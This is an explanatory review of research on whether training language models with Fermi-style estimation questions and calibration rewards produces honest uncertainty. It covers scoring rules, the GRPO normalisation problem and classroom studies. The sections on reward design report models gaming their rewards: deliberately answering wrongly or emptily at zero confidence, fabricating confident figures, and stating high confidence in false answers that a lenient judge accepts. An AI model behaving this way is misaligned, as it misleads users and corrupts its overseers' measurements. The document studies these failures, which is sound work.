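# Does training on estimation questions without known answers teach language models honest uncertainty?

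## The question and the ideas it needs

A language model is a program that learns from a very large body of writing which pieces of text tend to follow which, then uses those patterns to produce text piece by piece. People often ask language models questions whose answers nobody can look up, such as the size of a market, the result of next year's vote, or the likely value of a blank spreadsheet cell. These are underdetermined estimation questions, meaning that the answerer doesn't have enough information to determine the answer. The best reply is therefore an estimate with a stated uncertainty.

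A model trained on thousands of such questions might learn to state its uncertainty honestly in all its work, or it might learn to produce plausible figures and present them as facts. No known study has trained a model on estimation puzzles and then checked its honesty on other tasks, so the evidence has to come from related experiments.

### One estimate, worked through

"How many piano tuners work in Chicago?" is the standard example of a Fermi problem, named after the physicist Enrico Fermi. *Fermi problems as a hub for task design* (Bergman Ärlebäck and Albarracín, 2024) describes his method, which is to break the question into simpler ones, make an educated guess at each, and combine the guesses.

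Metropolitan Chicago has roughly 9 million people. Suppose there is one piano for every 50 of them, the average piano is tuned every two years, a tuning takes two hours including travel, and a tuner works 1,500 hours a year. Then the area has 180,000 pianos, which need 90,000 tunings a year. Those tunings take 180,000 hours, which is enough work for 120 tuners.

The population figure is reliable, but the other four numbers are guesses. Suppose the estimator is 90% confident that each guess is right to within a factor of 2 (for example, one piano for every 25 to 100 people). Multiplying numbers adds their logarithms, and on a base-2 logarithmic scale each guess has a 90% range of ±1. If the errors are independent and log-normal, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve, the variances of those logarithms add. The sum of the four then has a 90% range of ±√4 = ±2, so the product is good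 to within a factor of 2² = 4, and an honest 90% range around the estimate of 120 is 30 to 480.

That calculation depends heavily on the errors being independent. If they are perfectly correlated and all push the answer the same way, the ranges themselves add up to ±4. The factor becomes 2⁴ = 16 and the range runs from about 8 to about 1,900. For a correlation ρ between every pair of errors, the exponent is √(4 + 12ρ), so even ρ = 0.5 gives a factor of about 9. Errors can easily be correlated. For example, someone from a musical family may overestimate both how many people own pianos and how often they tune them. Pooling answers from several models has the same problem, because errors that the models share do not cancel. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) examines this limit on Fermi problems.

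Honest uncertainty means stating the uncertainty that one's own information supports, in whatever form the task calls for. A model might honestly answer the Chicago question, "Around 120, and I would be surprised by fewer than 30 or more than 480. How often people tune their pianos is the guess I would check first." A fabricated answer might be, "There are 137 piano tuners in Chicago." A fabrication is a specific answer presented as known when the model has no adequate basis for it, so this answer would be one even if 137 turned out to be closer to the truth than 120.

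Either reply is hard to check. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, the US agency that counts jobs, put the number of people who repair or tune musical instruments of any kind in metropolitan Chicago at 350 in May 2023, up from 290 in May 2022. Neither figure gives a separate count for pianos, and the total rose by about a fifth in a year.

A trainer who wants to score estimates therefore needs an answer key, a set of true answers to score against, and keys for Fermi problems differ in how precisely they state those answers. In *How Much Coffee Was Consumed During EMNLP 2019?*, Kalyan, Kumar and colleagues (2021) published a collection of Fermi problems with worked solutions. One asks how many litres of water a school uses in a week, and the key gives 65,016, which is 7 days times 18 litres times 516 students. A five-day school week would give 46,440. Kalyan and colleagues acknowledge that their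 supporting facts are not always accurate and present each solution as one possible approach, but those caveats are missing from the "65,016 L" that a model learns to reproduce. *LLMs are Overconfident* (2025), which finds that models are too sure of their ranges, uses a test set with less precise answers, each a whole power of ten.

### Three meanings of "no ground truth"

Researchers call the correct answer to a question its ground truth. The phrase "no ground truth" covers three distinct situations that call for different replies and allow different kinds of training.

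Sometimes the trainer has the answer and the model cannot know it. *OPENESTIMATE* (Renda, Ross and colleagues, 2025) built such questions by filtering large public datasets on randomly chosen conditions. One question asks for the average weight of US adults who have diabetes and whose blood mercury falls in a given range. Anyone with the data can compute the figure, but it is unlikely to appear in the text a model learned from. Obscure trivia is similar, and so are forecasts once the event has happened. Most training experiments bear on this situation, because a trainer who has the answer can score both the model's answer and its confidence in it. But many of them use ordinary questions whose answers the model could have known, which makes them less like estimation.

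Nobody involved in training knows the answer to the piano tuner question. The trainer can reward only substitutes for truth: the form of the reply, its agreement with the model's other attempts, or another model's evaluation of it. Experiments in training without labels, such as *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), are relevant here, and so is classroom research on Fermi problems, where the teacher often has no exact answer either.

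In the last situation, the question lacks information that any answer needs. *AbstentionOPSD* (Li and Gu, 2026) uses the example of a 36-minute payphone call whose price drops to 20 cents a minute after the sixteenth minute, but the problem omits the opening rate. The rate belongs to an invented story, so knowledge of the world can't supply it. The right response is to abstain, which means withholding a definite answer by admitting ignorance, asking for the missing figure or pointing out the flaw. Unlike in the piano tuner question, abstaining here loses no information. Experiments that train models to abstain are mainly relevant to this situation.

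*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) draws a similar distinction between questions that no added detail would make answerable and questions that more context would settle. Models often fail to make such distinctions. *Beyond "I Don't Know"* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) asked 18 models to label each question they could not answer as either missing information or beyond their own ability. On knowledge questions, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, scored 69.8 out of 100 at recognising missing information but 4.0 at recognising its own limits. A model that handles flawed questions well can therefore still make up answers to questions that are too hard for it.

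### Training, and how to measure what it did

Two kinds of training recur in the evidence. Fine-tuning further trains a model that has already learned from general text, using a smaller set of examples, usually questions paired with replies to imitate. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies, a rule or another model scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The simplest scoring scheme is a correctness-only reward, which gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. A calibration reward also scores the model's stated confidence, using a proper scoring rule, which gives the highest average score when the model reports its true belief.

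A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches the share of its answers that are correct. For example, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence should be correct. Renda and colleagues apply the same idea to estimates of quantities, where 90% ranges should contain the true value 90% of the time. Discrimination is the separate skill of giving correct answers more confidence than wrong ones.

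Studies mostly report three measures. Expected calibration error (ECE) groups answers by stated confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. The Brier score averages (c − z)², where c is the confidence and z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better for both. AUROC is the probability that a randomly picked right answer has higher confidence than a randomly picked wrong one, with ties counting half, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

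Suppose a model answers ten questions. It states 0.9 confidence on five answers, of which three are right, and 0.8 on the other five, of which two are right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.3 and 0.4, which average to an ECE of 0.35. The table compares those confidences with three other ways of rating the same ten answers.

| Confidences | On the five right answers | On the five wrong answers | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
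|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 | 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | 0.35 | 0.365 | 0.60 |
| All lowered by 0.3 | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.6, 0.6, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.245 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 on everything | 0.5 throughout | 0.5 throughout | 0.00 | 0.250 | 0.50 |
| Better sorted | 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.2 | 0.8, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.00 | 0.160 | 0.80 |

The second row shows blanket caution, which lowers confidence on every answer. This removes most of the calibration error and cuts the Brier score by a third, but it doesn't help a reader tell which answers to trust. The third row is the extreme case, with perfect calibration and no discrimination. For ranges, the equivalent of blanket caution is to widen every range by the same factor.

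This happens in real training. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with a calibration reward. ECE fell but AUROC did not rise, and the model mostly moved between the same few confidence values. An answer key also seems to matter more for calibration than for discrimination. In *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1-mini to report how often its repeated answers to a question agreed. On exam questions, this gave an ECE of 0.31, compared with 0.05 when they first used the key to convert agreement into observed accuracy. AUROC hardly differed, at 0.65 and 0.68. A fall in ECE alone is therefore weak evidence of honest uncertainty.

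A single confidence number also won't cover all three situations. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (Wagner, 2026) tested whether the probabilities five models gave their own answers could separate answerable from unanswerable questions. The AUROC was between 0.54 and 0.67. Classifiers that read the models' internal states reached 0.97 to 0.99, but the wording of the questions alone gave 0.87, so much of that success may come from surface cues. A model trained to estimate accurately how likely its answers are to be right could still fail to notice that a question has no answer.

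### Habit, invention or format

Transfer occurs when a change learned on one kind of task also appears on another. The new task may have a different subject, answer format or way for a model to express doubt. Rival accounts of estimation training differ on how far transfer goes.

The hopeful view is that practice in estimation builds a habit that transfers to other tasks. To give a good range, a model has to recognize which of its inputs are uncertain, and that should help wherever inputs are uncertain. Li and Gu provide some of the most suggestive evidence. They trained Qwen3-4B on only the payphone problem, which lacks a needed rate, to match what the same model writes when a prompt invites it to abstain on unanswerable questions. After ten updates, the share of unanswerable questions it handled correctly rose from 47.0% to 86.1%, in tests that included history and graduate-level science.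 When they restored the missing rate and repeated the training, the share was 45.8%. But training on a different solvable problem raised it to 60.9%, so the missing premise may not explain the whole gain. The training also taught the model when to abstain, which is a different skill from estimating.

The opposing view is that estimation training teaches models to invent numbers and state them confidently. A Fermi problem requires the model to fill each gap with a plausible number and calculate a total. If the reward depends only on that total, the model is not discouraged from sounding certain. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that ordinary training and grading already favour guessing over admitting uncertainty. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) reports that rewarding only correctness often worsens calibration and increases wrong answers in other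 areas. Kirichenko and colleagues found that models fine-tuned for step-by-step reasoning abstained 24% less on average than their ordinary counterparts.

Both accounts could be right about different training designs. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, fine-tuned the same model on trivia in several ways. When it was trained to give the true answers to questions beyond its knowledge, it later invented answers to unfamiliar questions. When it was trained to reply "I don't know" to those questions, it increasingly gave that reply to unfamiliar questions instead. This suggests that how a model handles unfamiliar questions depends on the replies it was trained to give to questions it couldn't answer.

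Another possibility is that training changes how a model expresses uncertainty only in the format it was trained on. Steyvers and colleagues found that teaching GPT-4.1-mini to state numerical confidence raised AUROC on subjects outside the training set, from 0.71 to 0.75 in medicine and from 0.58 to 0.63 in law. But the model became no better at choosing which of two questions it was more likely to get right. Training on both tasks together brought broader gains.

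| Where the test looks | Transferable habit | Confident invention | Trained format only |
|---|---|---|---|
| New subjects, same format | Better calibration and discrimination | High confidence in baseless answers | Better calibration and discrimination |
| New formats | Gains reach ranges, comparisons and abstention | Invented premises, fewer abstentions | No gain |
| Ordinary prose | Hedges fall on the shaky claims | More unsupported names, dates and figures | No change |

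Much of the encouraging evidence falls in the first row, which cannot show whether a model has learned a general habit or only a trained format. Ren and colleagues, for example, trained two models on altered maths problems alone and saw gains on knowledge questions too, but the models expressed doubt there with the same labels they had practised. Only tests in new formats and free prose can distinguish the two. In prose, a model that had learned blanket caution would hedge all its claims equally, including the well-supported ones.

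The payphone problem gives the most direct comparison between the habit of estimating and the invention of facts, because Fermi practice teaches a model to supply plausible values for missing numbers. A model might guess an opening rate of 30 cents a minute and reply that the call cost $8.80, or it might reply that the problem omits the opening rate and that at 30 cents a minute the call would cost $8.80. Both replies use the same guess and arithmetic, so a reward based only on the final figure would be the same for both.

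## What scoring rules reward, and what they need

To tell a careful estimate from a made-up one, the trainer has to score the stated uncertainty as well as the final figure. Under a proper scoring rule, the model can't improve its expected score by sounding more or less sure than it is. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule strictly proper if every report other than the true belief has a worse expected score. Most of this theory is older than language models. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, trace it from a 1956 result by McCarthy through work in the 1970s on forecasting in meteorology, economics and psychology.

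### Why the true belief is the best report

Suppose a model gives an answer that it believes is right with probability p, and states a confidence of c. Under the Brier score it pays (1 − c)² if the answer is right and c² if it is wrong. Its expected cost is

p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = (c − p)² + p(1 − p).

Only the first term depends on c, and it is zero only when c = p, so the honest report is the single best one.

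The logarithmic score gives a reward of ln c for a right answer and ln(1 − c) for a wrong one. The expected reward, p ln c + (1 − p) ln(1 − c), has slope p/c − (1 − p)/(1 − c). That slope is positive when c is below p and negative when c is above p, so the expected reward is again highest at c = p.

Some reasonable-looking scores fail this test. If the penalty is the gap between confidence c and the outcome, 1 − c for a right answer and c for a wrong one, the expected penalty is p + (1 − 2p)c. When p is above 0.5, this falls as c rises, so a model that is 60% sure does best by claiming certainty.

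Under both the Brier and logarithmic scores, a model does best on average by stating its actual confidence, but the logarithmic score penalizes exaggeration more heavily. A model that is 60% sure and states 90% loses an extra 0.09 on average under the Brier score and 0.31 under the logarithmic score. If it states 99%, the extra losses are 0.15 and 1.18. At 100% the logarithmic loss is infinite, so *Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) caps confidence just short of 0 and 1 when training with this score.

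Proper scores reward discrimination as well as calibration. An honest model's average Brier penalty is the average of p(1 − p), which shrinks as its beliefs move towards 0 or 1. In the earlier ten-question example, stating 0.5 for every answer gave a penalty of 0.25 and sorting the answers into 0.8 and 0.2 gave 0.16, although both were perfectly calibrated. Giving every answer the same cautious probability is therefore best only for a model that cannot tell its good answers from its bad ones.

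### Scores for ranges and whole distributions

Estimates of quantities need a different score, because "right" and "wrong" hardly apply to a guess at the number of piano tuners. For ranges, the usual choice is the Winkler interval score, which *LLMs are Overconfident* applies to Fermi problems. For a range from L to U that should contain the truth with probability 1 − α, the cost is

(U − L) + (2/α) × (distance from the truth to the nearest end of the range, or 0 if the truth is inside).

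A 90% range has α = 0.1, so each unit by which it misses the true answer adds 20 to the penalty. When answers are given as powers of ten, one unit is a factor of ten. If the true answer is 10⁷, the range [4, 6] gets a penalty of 2 for its width plus 20 × 1 for the miss, or 22 in total. The range [3, 8] contains the answer, so its penalty is only its width, 5. If the true answer were 10⁵, both ranges would contain it, and their penalties would be 2 and 5.

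The best range runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile of the model's belief. Raising the upper end by a small amount d always adds d to the penalty, and it subtracts 20d if the truth lies above that end. Raising it therefore lowers the expected penalty as long as the chance that the truth lies above it is more than 1 in 20. The same argument applies to the lower end.

The piano tuner estimate shows how this rule scores an invented figure. On the same scale, the honest range of 30 to 480 has a width of 1.2. The invented figure of 137, given without a range, has no width, so its penalty comes entirely from its error. If a reliable count gave 60 tuners, the penalty would be 7.2 for the invented figure and 1.2 for the range. The invented figure would score better only if the true number fell between about 119 and 157.

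The best range is the same whether the trainer scores raw values or exponents, because changing the scale doesn't change which value sits at each percentile. But it does change how much each question counts. On raw values, one miss on the number of pennies that would cover Pennsylvania (about 10¹³) would outweigh every question about the force of a tennis serve (about 10³ newtons).

For a model that states a whole probability distribution, the standard choice is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS):

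CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1[x ≥ y])² dx.

Here F(x) is the stated probability that the quantity is at most x, y is the true value, and the bracket equals 1 when x is at least y and 0 otherwise. At each x, the integrand is the Brier score for the claim "the quantity is at most x". The true belief minimises each of these Brier scores, so it minimises their total. Waghmare and Ziegel credit the score to Matheson and Winkler (1976) and confirm that it is strictly proper.

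CRPS penalizes misses less heavily than the interval score does. If the truth is 7 and a model spreads its belief evenly over [4, 6], the penalty is 1.67. If it spreads its belief evenly over [3, 8], the penalty is 0.87. A point estimate of 5 receives a penalty of 2, its distance from the truth. The narrower range's penalty is about twice the wider range's, compared with more than four times under the interval score.

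### Rewarding the right answer too

Those proofs assume the answer is fixed. In reinforcement learning, the model chooses both its answer and its confidence, and a score that is safe when the model chooses only its confidence can be unsafe when it chooses both.

*Beyond Binary Rewards* adds a correctness reward of 1 to the Brier score, so that the total is z − (c − z)², where z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The correctness part doesn't depend on c, so the best report is still c = p. At that report the expected total is

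p − p(1 − p) = p².

Since p² rises with p, the model also scores highest by choosing the answer most likely to be right. An answer with a 40% chance of being right scores 0.16 on average, one with a 30% chance scores 0.09, and deliberate nonsense given with zero confidence scores 0.

Without the correctness reward, the nonsense wins. The Brier score alone gives an honest model −p(1 − p), or −0.21 at p = 0.3, while a reply that is certainly wrong, with a stated confidence of 0, scores a perfect 0. Adding the correctness reward to the logarithmic score doesn't remove the problem. At p = 0.3 the expected total is

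0.3 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.7 ln 0.7 ≈ −0.31,

which is again worse than the 0 for a deliberate error. The table gives the expected reward for an honest attempt at several chances of success. A negative entry means that the model would earn more by answering wrongly on purpose.

| Reward | p = 0.1 | p = 0.3 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.7 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
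| Correctness + Brier | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.81 |
| Correctness + 2 × Brier | −0.08 | −0.12 | 0.00 | 0.28 | 0.72 |
| Correctness + logarithmic | −0.23 | −0.31 | −0.19 | 0.09 | 0.57 |
| Brier alone | −0.09 | −0.21 | −0.25 | −0.21 | −0.09 |

The negative entries in the three mixed rewards are on the left, where the model is unlikely to be right. Many estimation questions also fall in that range, at least if the trainer demands an exact answer. A badly designed reward is therefore more dangerous for estimation training than for training on questions the model can mostly answer.

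### Deliberate errors in practice

*Beyond Binary Rewards* tested this on a small guessing game. The model saw up to five draws from five options with unknown probabilities and had to predict the next draw. The prompt allowed it to answer −1 with confidence 0 if it was really unsure. When trained with correctness plus the logarithmic score, the model gave that reply to nearly every question, so its accuracy and its calibration error (ECE) were both 0. With correctness plus the Brier score, it kept guessing and was right 34.4% of the time, with a calibration error of 0.02. The logarithmic version did much less harm on HotpotQA, a set of questions about supplied paragraphs, where accuracy was 59.5%, compared with 62.1% for the Brier version. But when the model was trained on HotpotQA with the Brier score alone, it gave empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, so its accuracy fell to zero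 while its calibration would be recorded as perfect.

*On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) identifies the rewards under which a model never gains by giving worse answers. Let f(c) be the reward for a right answer at confidence c, and g(c) the reward for a wrong one. Under a proper scheme, a small increase in p, the probability that the answer is right, changes an honest model's expected reward at a rate of f(p) − g(p). Better answers therefore never lower the expected reward if a right answer always earns at least as much as a wrong one at the same confidence. If f never falls and g never rises as confidence increases, this condition only needs to be checked near zero confidence.

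When the reward is correctness plus k times the Brier score, f is 1 − k and g is 0 at zero confidence, so the scheme is safe only if k is at most 1. With the logarithmic score, f falls towards minus infinity as confidence approaches zero, so no weight makes the scheme completely safe, but a small weight limits the danger to very low confidences. Tan and colleagues used a weight of 1/ln 202, which is safe for any confidence above 1/203, and saw no loss of accuracy.

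They trained Qwen 2.5 (3B), a small open model, with each reward. One of their datasets was a version of HotpotQA with two source paragraphs removed at random, so that the model sometimes had to answer from memory. Accuracy there was as follows:

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness + Brier | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness + 2 × Brier | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
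| Correctness + logarithmic | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |

The proportional losses in accuracy were largest on hard questions, as the theory predicts. Doubling the Brier weight reduced accuracy by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones. By the end of training, the model sometimes replied "Unknown" with confidence 0. Tan and colleagues count that as a form of cheating because their questions all have answers, but the same reply would be right for a question that has none.

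The theory predicts the direction of the damage better than its size. The break-even chance of success is 0.5 for the doubled Brier score and about 0.65 for the logarithmic one. On DeepMath-103K, a set of maths problems on which the correctness-only model scored between 39% and 53%, both rewards drove accuracy to zero. On the hard questions in another maths set, BigMath, the correctness-only model scored only 32%, yet accuracy fell to 27% with the logarithmic score and hardly changed with the doubled Brier score. Even a hybrid of the Brier and logarithmic scores that meets all the conditions reduced accuracy on DeepMath-103K, scoring 33% on easy problems against 53% for correctness alone.

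Bani-Harouni and colleagues prevent deliberate errors in another way. They have the model write its answer first, then treat that answer as fixed and train only the confidence that follows. The model can't increase its reward by answering badly, so the logarithmic score becomes safe to use. However, this training can't improve the answers.

### The abstention threshold

A trainer can also reward honesty without asking for a number, by making wrong answers cost more than silence. Kalai and colleagues propose giving 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. A model with probability p of being right expects

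p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

from answering. This is positive only if p is greater than t, so t is the confidence above which answering is worthwhile. A threshold of 0.5 needs a penalty of 1, a threshold of 0.75 a penalty of 3, and a threshold of 0.9 a penalty of 9. At t = 0 errors cost nothing and the scheme turns into the correctness-only reward, under which a model with any chance of being right should guess.

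Kalai and colleagues want the threshold stated in the question, so that a model can guess freely in a quiz and hold back when errors have serious consequences. In a later version of this work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) gave four leading models of late 2025 such instructions on 4,326 factual questions. At thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, all four scored below zero, which is worse than a program would score by always answering "I don't know".

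This scheme is closely related to the calibration reward. Tan and colleagues prove that averaging the threshold quiz over many values of t, with any positive weights that keep the average finite, gives a reward that is proper and safe from deliberate errors. Stating a confidence of c is then equivalent to answering every quiz with a threshold below c and abstaining from the rest. With weights of 2(1 − t), a right answer earns 2c − c² and a wrong one −c², which is exactly correctness plus Brier. The model learns much less from a single threshold, because it only has to learn whether its chance of being right is above or below t.

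The threshold has another weakness for estimation, which Kalai and colleagues acknowledge. It does not account for the size of an error. If the true number of tuners were 120, answers of 137 and 13,700 would incur the same penalty, and the scheme would have no way to score a useful range. Interval scores and CRPS fit such questions better, while the threshold fits the payphone problem, where abstaining is the right response.

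### A step in training that can undo the score

The training algorithm can cancel the effect of even a proper score. Many trainers use GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which samples several replies to each question, subtracts the group's average reward from each reply's reward, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) shows that this division can erase the abstention threshold. Suppose six of eight replies are right and two are wrong. Whether a wrong answer loses 1 point or 9, the division turns the rewards into +0.58 for each right reply and −1.73 for each wrong one, so the model is trained the same way in both cases. An earlier attempt to train one model for many thresholds failed, and He and colleagues attribute the failure to this division. When they removed it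 and scaled down the largest penalties, their model did abstain more as the threshold rose.

The division can also make a proper score produce overconfidence, as Bereket and Leskovec (2025) found in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*. Suppose an event has an 80% chance of happening and the model's sampled forecasts are 75% and 85%. Under the logarithmic score, the higher forecast does better by 0.125 if the event happens and worse by 0.511 if it doesn't. Weighted by their chances, the gain and the loss are almost equal (0.100 and 0.102), so training barely moves the forecasts, as it should. The division makes the gain and the loss the same size. Because the gain occurs four times out of five, training then pushes the model towards certainty. With more than two possible outcomes, *AlphaBet* (2026) shows that the distortion can also flatten a forecast or shift probability from one outcome to another.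 Leaving out the division, as Tan and colleagues and *Beyond Binary Rewards* both do, remedies this.

### Belief about the label

A scoring rule rewards the model for reporting its belief about whatever label the trainer uses, and that label may not be the truth. Suppose nobody knows the answers and the trainer asks another model to judge them. The judge accepts 90% of plausible answers, but only 30% of plausible answers are true. If the trained model can't predict which ones the judge will reject, its expected Brier penalty for stating confidence c is (c − 0.9)² + 0.09, so its best report is 0.9. An honest 0.3 would raise the expected penalty from 0.09 to 0.45. The model therefore learns to state 90% confidence in answers that are usually false, even though the scoring rule is working as designed.

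The other safeguards fail in the same way. Correctness plus Brier now gives the square of the chance that the judge accepts the answer, so the model scores best by giving the answer most likely to be accepted, whether or not it is true. If the judge is more likely to accept exact figures, that answer could be "137 tuners". An abstention threshold of 0.75 would not discourage a false answer either, because 0.9 is above the threshold. Experiments without answer keys are needed to find out how real judges and majority votes behave, but the concern is plausible. Kalai and colleagues warn that model graders sometimes mark incorrect bluffs as correct, and Tan and colleagues note that grading noise may affect the trained confidence.

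An answer key can cause a milder version of the problem. The key for the school water question in Kalyan and colleagues' collection assumes a seven-day school week. A model trained against many such solutions would score best by predicting the writers' assumptions, so its stated ranges would reflect uncertainty about those assumptions as well as about the true quantities.

The trainer's definition of "right" matters just as much. Under the assumptions behind the 30 to 480 range, the estimate of 120 tuners has about a 59% chance of being within a factor of 2 of the truth, and about a 9% chance of being within a factor of 1.1. Both confidences are honest and come from the same knowledge. A model that learned to say 59% under the looser definition would sound badly overconfident to a reader who assumed the stricter one.

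### The optimum covers only the training questions

All of these results describe a model that maximises its expected reward on the training questions. Real training may stop short of that maximum, in which case the shape of the score matters. Tan and colleagues compared rewards whose expected value is highest for honest confidence but which punish over- and underconfidence unequally, and the models mostly leaned towards the error that was punished less. He and colleagues call the threshold result "idealized behavior, not an empirical guarantee". With a target of at least 90% accuracy on the questions it answered rather than skipped, their 4-billion-parameter model averaged about 81% across eight benchmarks.

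A larger problem is that scoring rules don't constrain a model's answers to questions outside training, and better optimisation can't fix this. Two models could behave identically on every training question while, on other questions, one states its true confidence and the other always says 99%. Both would earn the same reward, so no scoring rule can favour the honest one. Which of them training produces depends on how the network generalises, and only experiments can settle that. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, the model trained on HotpotQA had an ECE of 0.03 on that task and an average of 0.21 on six others. That average was still about half the untrained model's 0.40, so some of the benefit carried over, though no theorem predicted how much.

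Rewarding a stated number likewise doesn't ensure that the prose around it expresses the same uncertainty. The calibration reward in *Beyond Binary Rewards* takes the confidence from a marked field at the end of the reply. A model that writes 0.3 there gets the same reward whether its explanation describes the tuning frequency as a guess or as an established fact.

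## What classroom research on Fermi problems has measured

Scoring theory cannot settle whether practice at estimating changes how anyone handles other questions. Classrooms have a much longer record of such practice than language models do. Physics teachers at American universities were setting Fermi problems by the mid-twentieth century, and some schools now introduce them in the first year of primary education. What students learn is only indirect evidence of what a model would learn, but if estimating itself builds a habit of honest uncertainty, a classroom is a likely place for someone to have noticed.

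### What teachers claim and what researchers have tested

Many teachers use Fermi problems to introduce mathematical modelling, the practice of describing a real situation in quantities and relations simple enough to calculate. Students can do this on a small scale, without equipment, by estimating how many people fit in the schoolyard. Teachers also hope to build number sense (a feel for how big things are) and critical thinking, such as questioning a figure in a newspaper. Engineers have a more practical reason to use Fermi problems, because a rough estimate can show whether a calculation that takes a lot of time and resources is worth doing.

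In *The use and potential of Fermi problems in the STEM disciplines*, Bergman Ärlebäck and Albarracín (2019) compared the arguments for using Fermi problems with the evidence. They reviewed 91 publications, of which 43 reported empirical studies and 30 drew on their authors' own teaching, and counted the arguments and research results on each subject.

| Subject | Arguments | Results |
|---|---|---|
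| Estimation skill | 7 | 0 |
| Number sense and beliefs | 7 | 3 |
| General problem solving | 38 | 13 |
| Modelling | 7 | 23 |
| Other | 1 | 2 |

The literature contained seven arguments that Fermi problems make people better at estimating, but no results to support them. The results on modelling mostly describe how students build and revise their solutions. Bergman Ärlebäck and Albarracín conclude that teachers can teach the method successfully, but add that most authors, including themselves, wrote about its potential and not its limits. Their records for each publication have no separate entry for students' confidence or for ranges.

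### Practice on easier problems first

*Supporting mathematical modelling by upscaling real context in a sequence of tasks*, by Albarracín, Segura and colleagues, reports an experiment with a comparison group. The researchers gave 154 grade 10 students in Valencia, aged 15 and 16, the hard problem of estimating how many trees are in Central Park. Fourteen teams first estimated how many people would fit in their own schoolyard, a local sports pavilion and the town hall square. Another 27 teams started with the Central Park problem.

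Thirteen of the 14 practised teams (93%) produced a complete solution, compared with 19 of the 27 others (70%). A solution counted as complete if it had a workable procedure for reaching an estimate, however far that estimate was from the truth, because Albarracín and colleagues were studying the students' models and not their accuracy. The evidence for a real difference is weak, with a p-value of 0.077 on one statistical test and 0.131 on a more conservative one. The practised teams had also spent 80 minutes on estimation problems in total, against 30 for the others. The groups were existing classes from two school years, although their mathematics grades were similar.

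Among the complete solutions, six of the 19 from unpractised teams allowed for trees that vary in size or spacing, but none of the 13 from practised teams did. Eleven of those 13 divided the park's area by the space one tree takes up. This difference matters more for honest uncertainty, because uneven tree cover is an important reason to doubt any single figure for the park. With so few teams, a gap this large would arise by chance about 6% of the time, so this evidence is no stronger than the main result. But practice may have made the students more fluent while drawing their attention away from the unevenness.

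The Central Park problem also has the same mathematical structure as the schoolyard problem, so success on it shows only that students can apply what they learned to a new subject in the same format. Albarracín and colleagues did not test the students on a different kind of task.

### How trainee teachers go wrong

In *Classification and Analysis of Pre-Service Teachers' Errors in Solving Fermi Problems*, Segura and Ferrando (2021) sorted 461 errors that trainee teachers made on four problems set around their own faculty. The trainees had to estimate how many people could shelter under a porch, how many tiles lay between two buildings, how many blades of grass grew in a plot, and how many cars could fit in the car park.

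The trainees made about 77% of the errors while setting up the problem, before any calculation. The most common error, with 100 cases, was misjudging what kind of quantity the problem involved. One trainee planned to multiply the number of tiles in a metre by the distance between the buildings, which gives the number of tiles in a single row. Another planned to divide the length of the car park by the area of a car. *Determination of Mistakes Made by Pre-Service Mathematics Teachers in Fermi Problem-Solving Performance* (Er, 2023) found middling performance among trainees in Turkey and attributed this mostly to weak estimates of dimensions.

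Errors in the set-up can make an honest range wrong. The range of 30 to 480 piano tuners covers doubt about each guessed factor, but not about whether the factors were multiplied and divided correctly. Someone who confuses a length with an area can give every input a careful range and still miss the truth by a factor of hundreds.

Segura and Ferrando used 13 types of error, none of which covers overstated precision. They counted estimates that clearly clashed with reality as errors, but found only nine. A trainee who reported an exact number of blades of grass without expressing any doubt would have made no error under this scheme.

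A later experiment had stronger controls but studied the setting instead of training. In *Impacto del entorno de resolución de problemas de Fermi en la complejidad*, Gallart, Segura and Albarracín (2025) randomly assigned 137 trainee teachers to solve the same four problems at the actual site, in a classroom with ChatGPT, or in a classroom without help. In each setting, 80% to 87% of solutions were complete. However, 40% of the solutions from the site included a realistic adjustment, such as subtracting the space taken up by trees, compared with 11% with ChatGPT and 6% in the classroom without it. Photographs on the question sheets showed the obstacles, but most of the trainees indoors ignored them.

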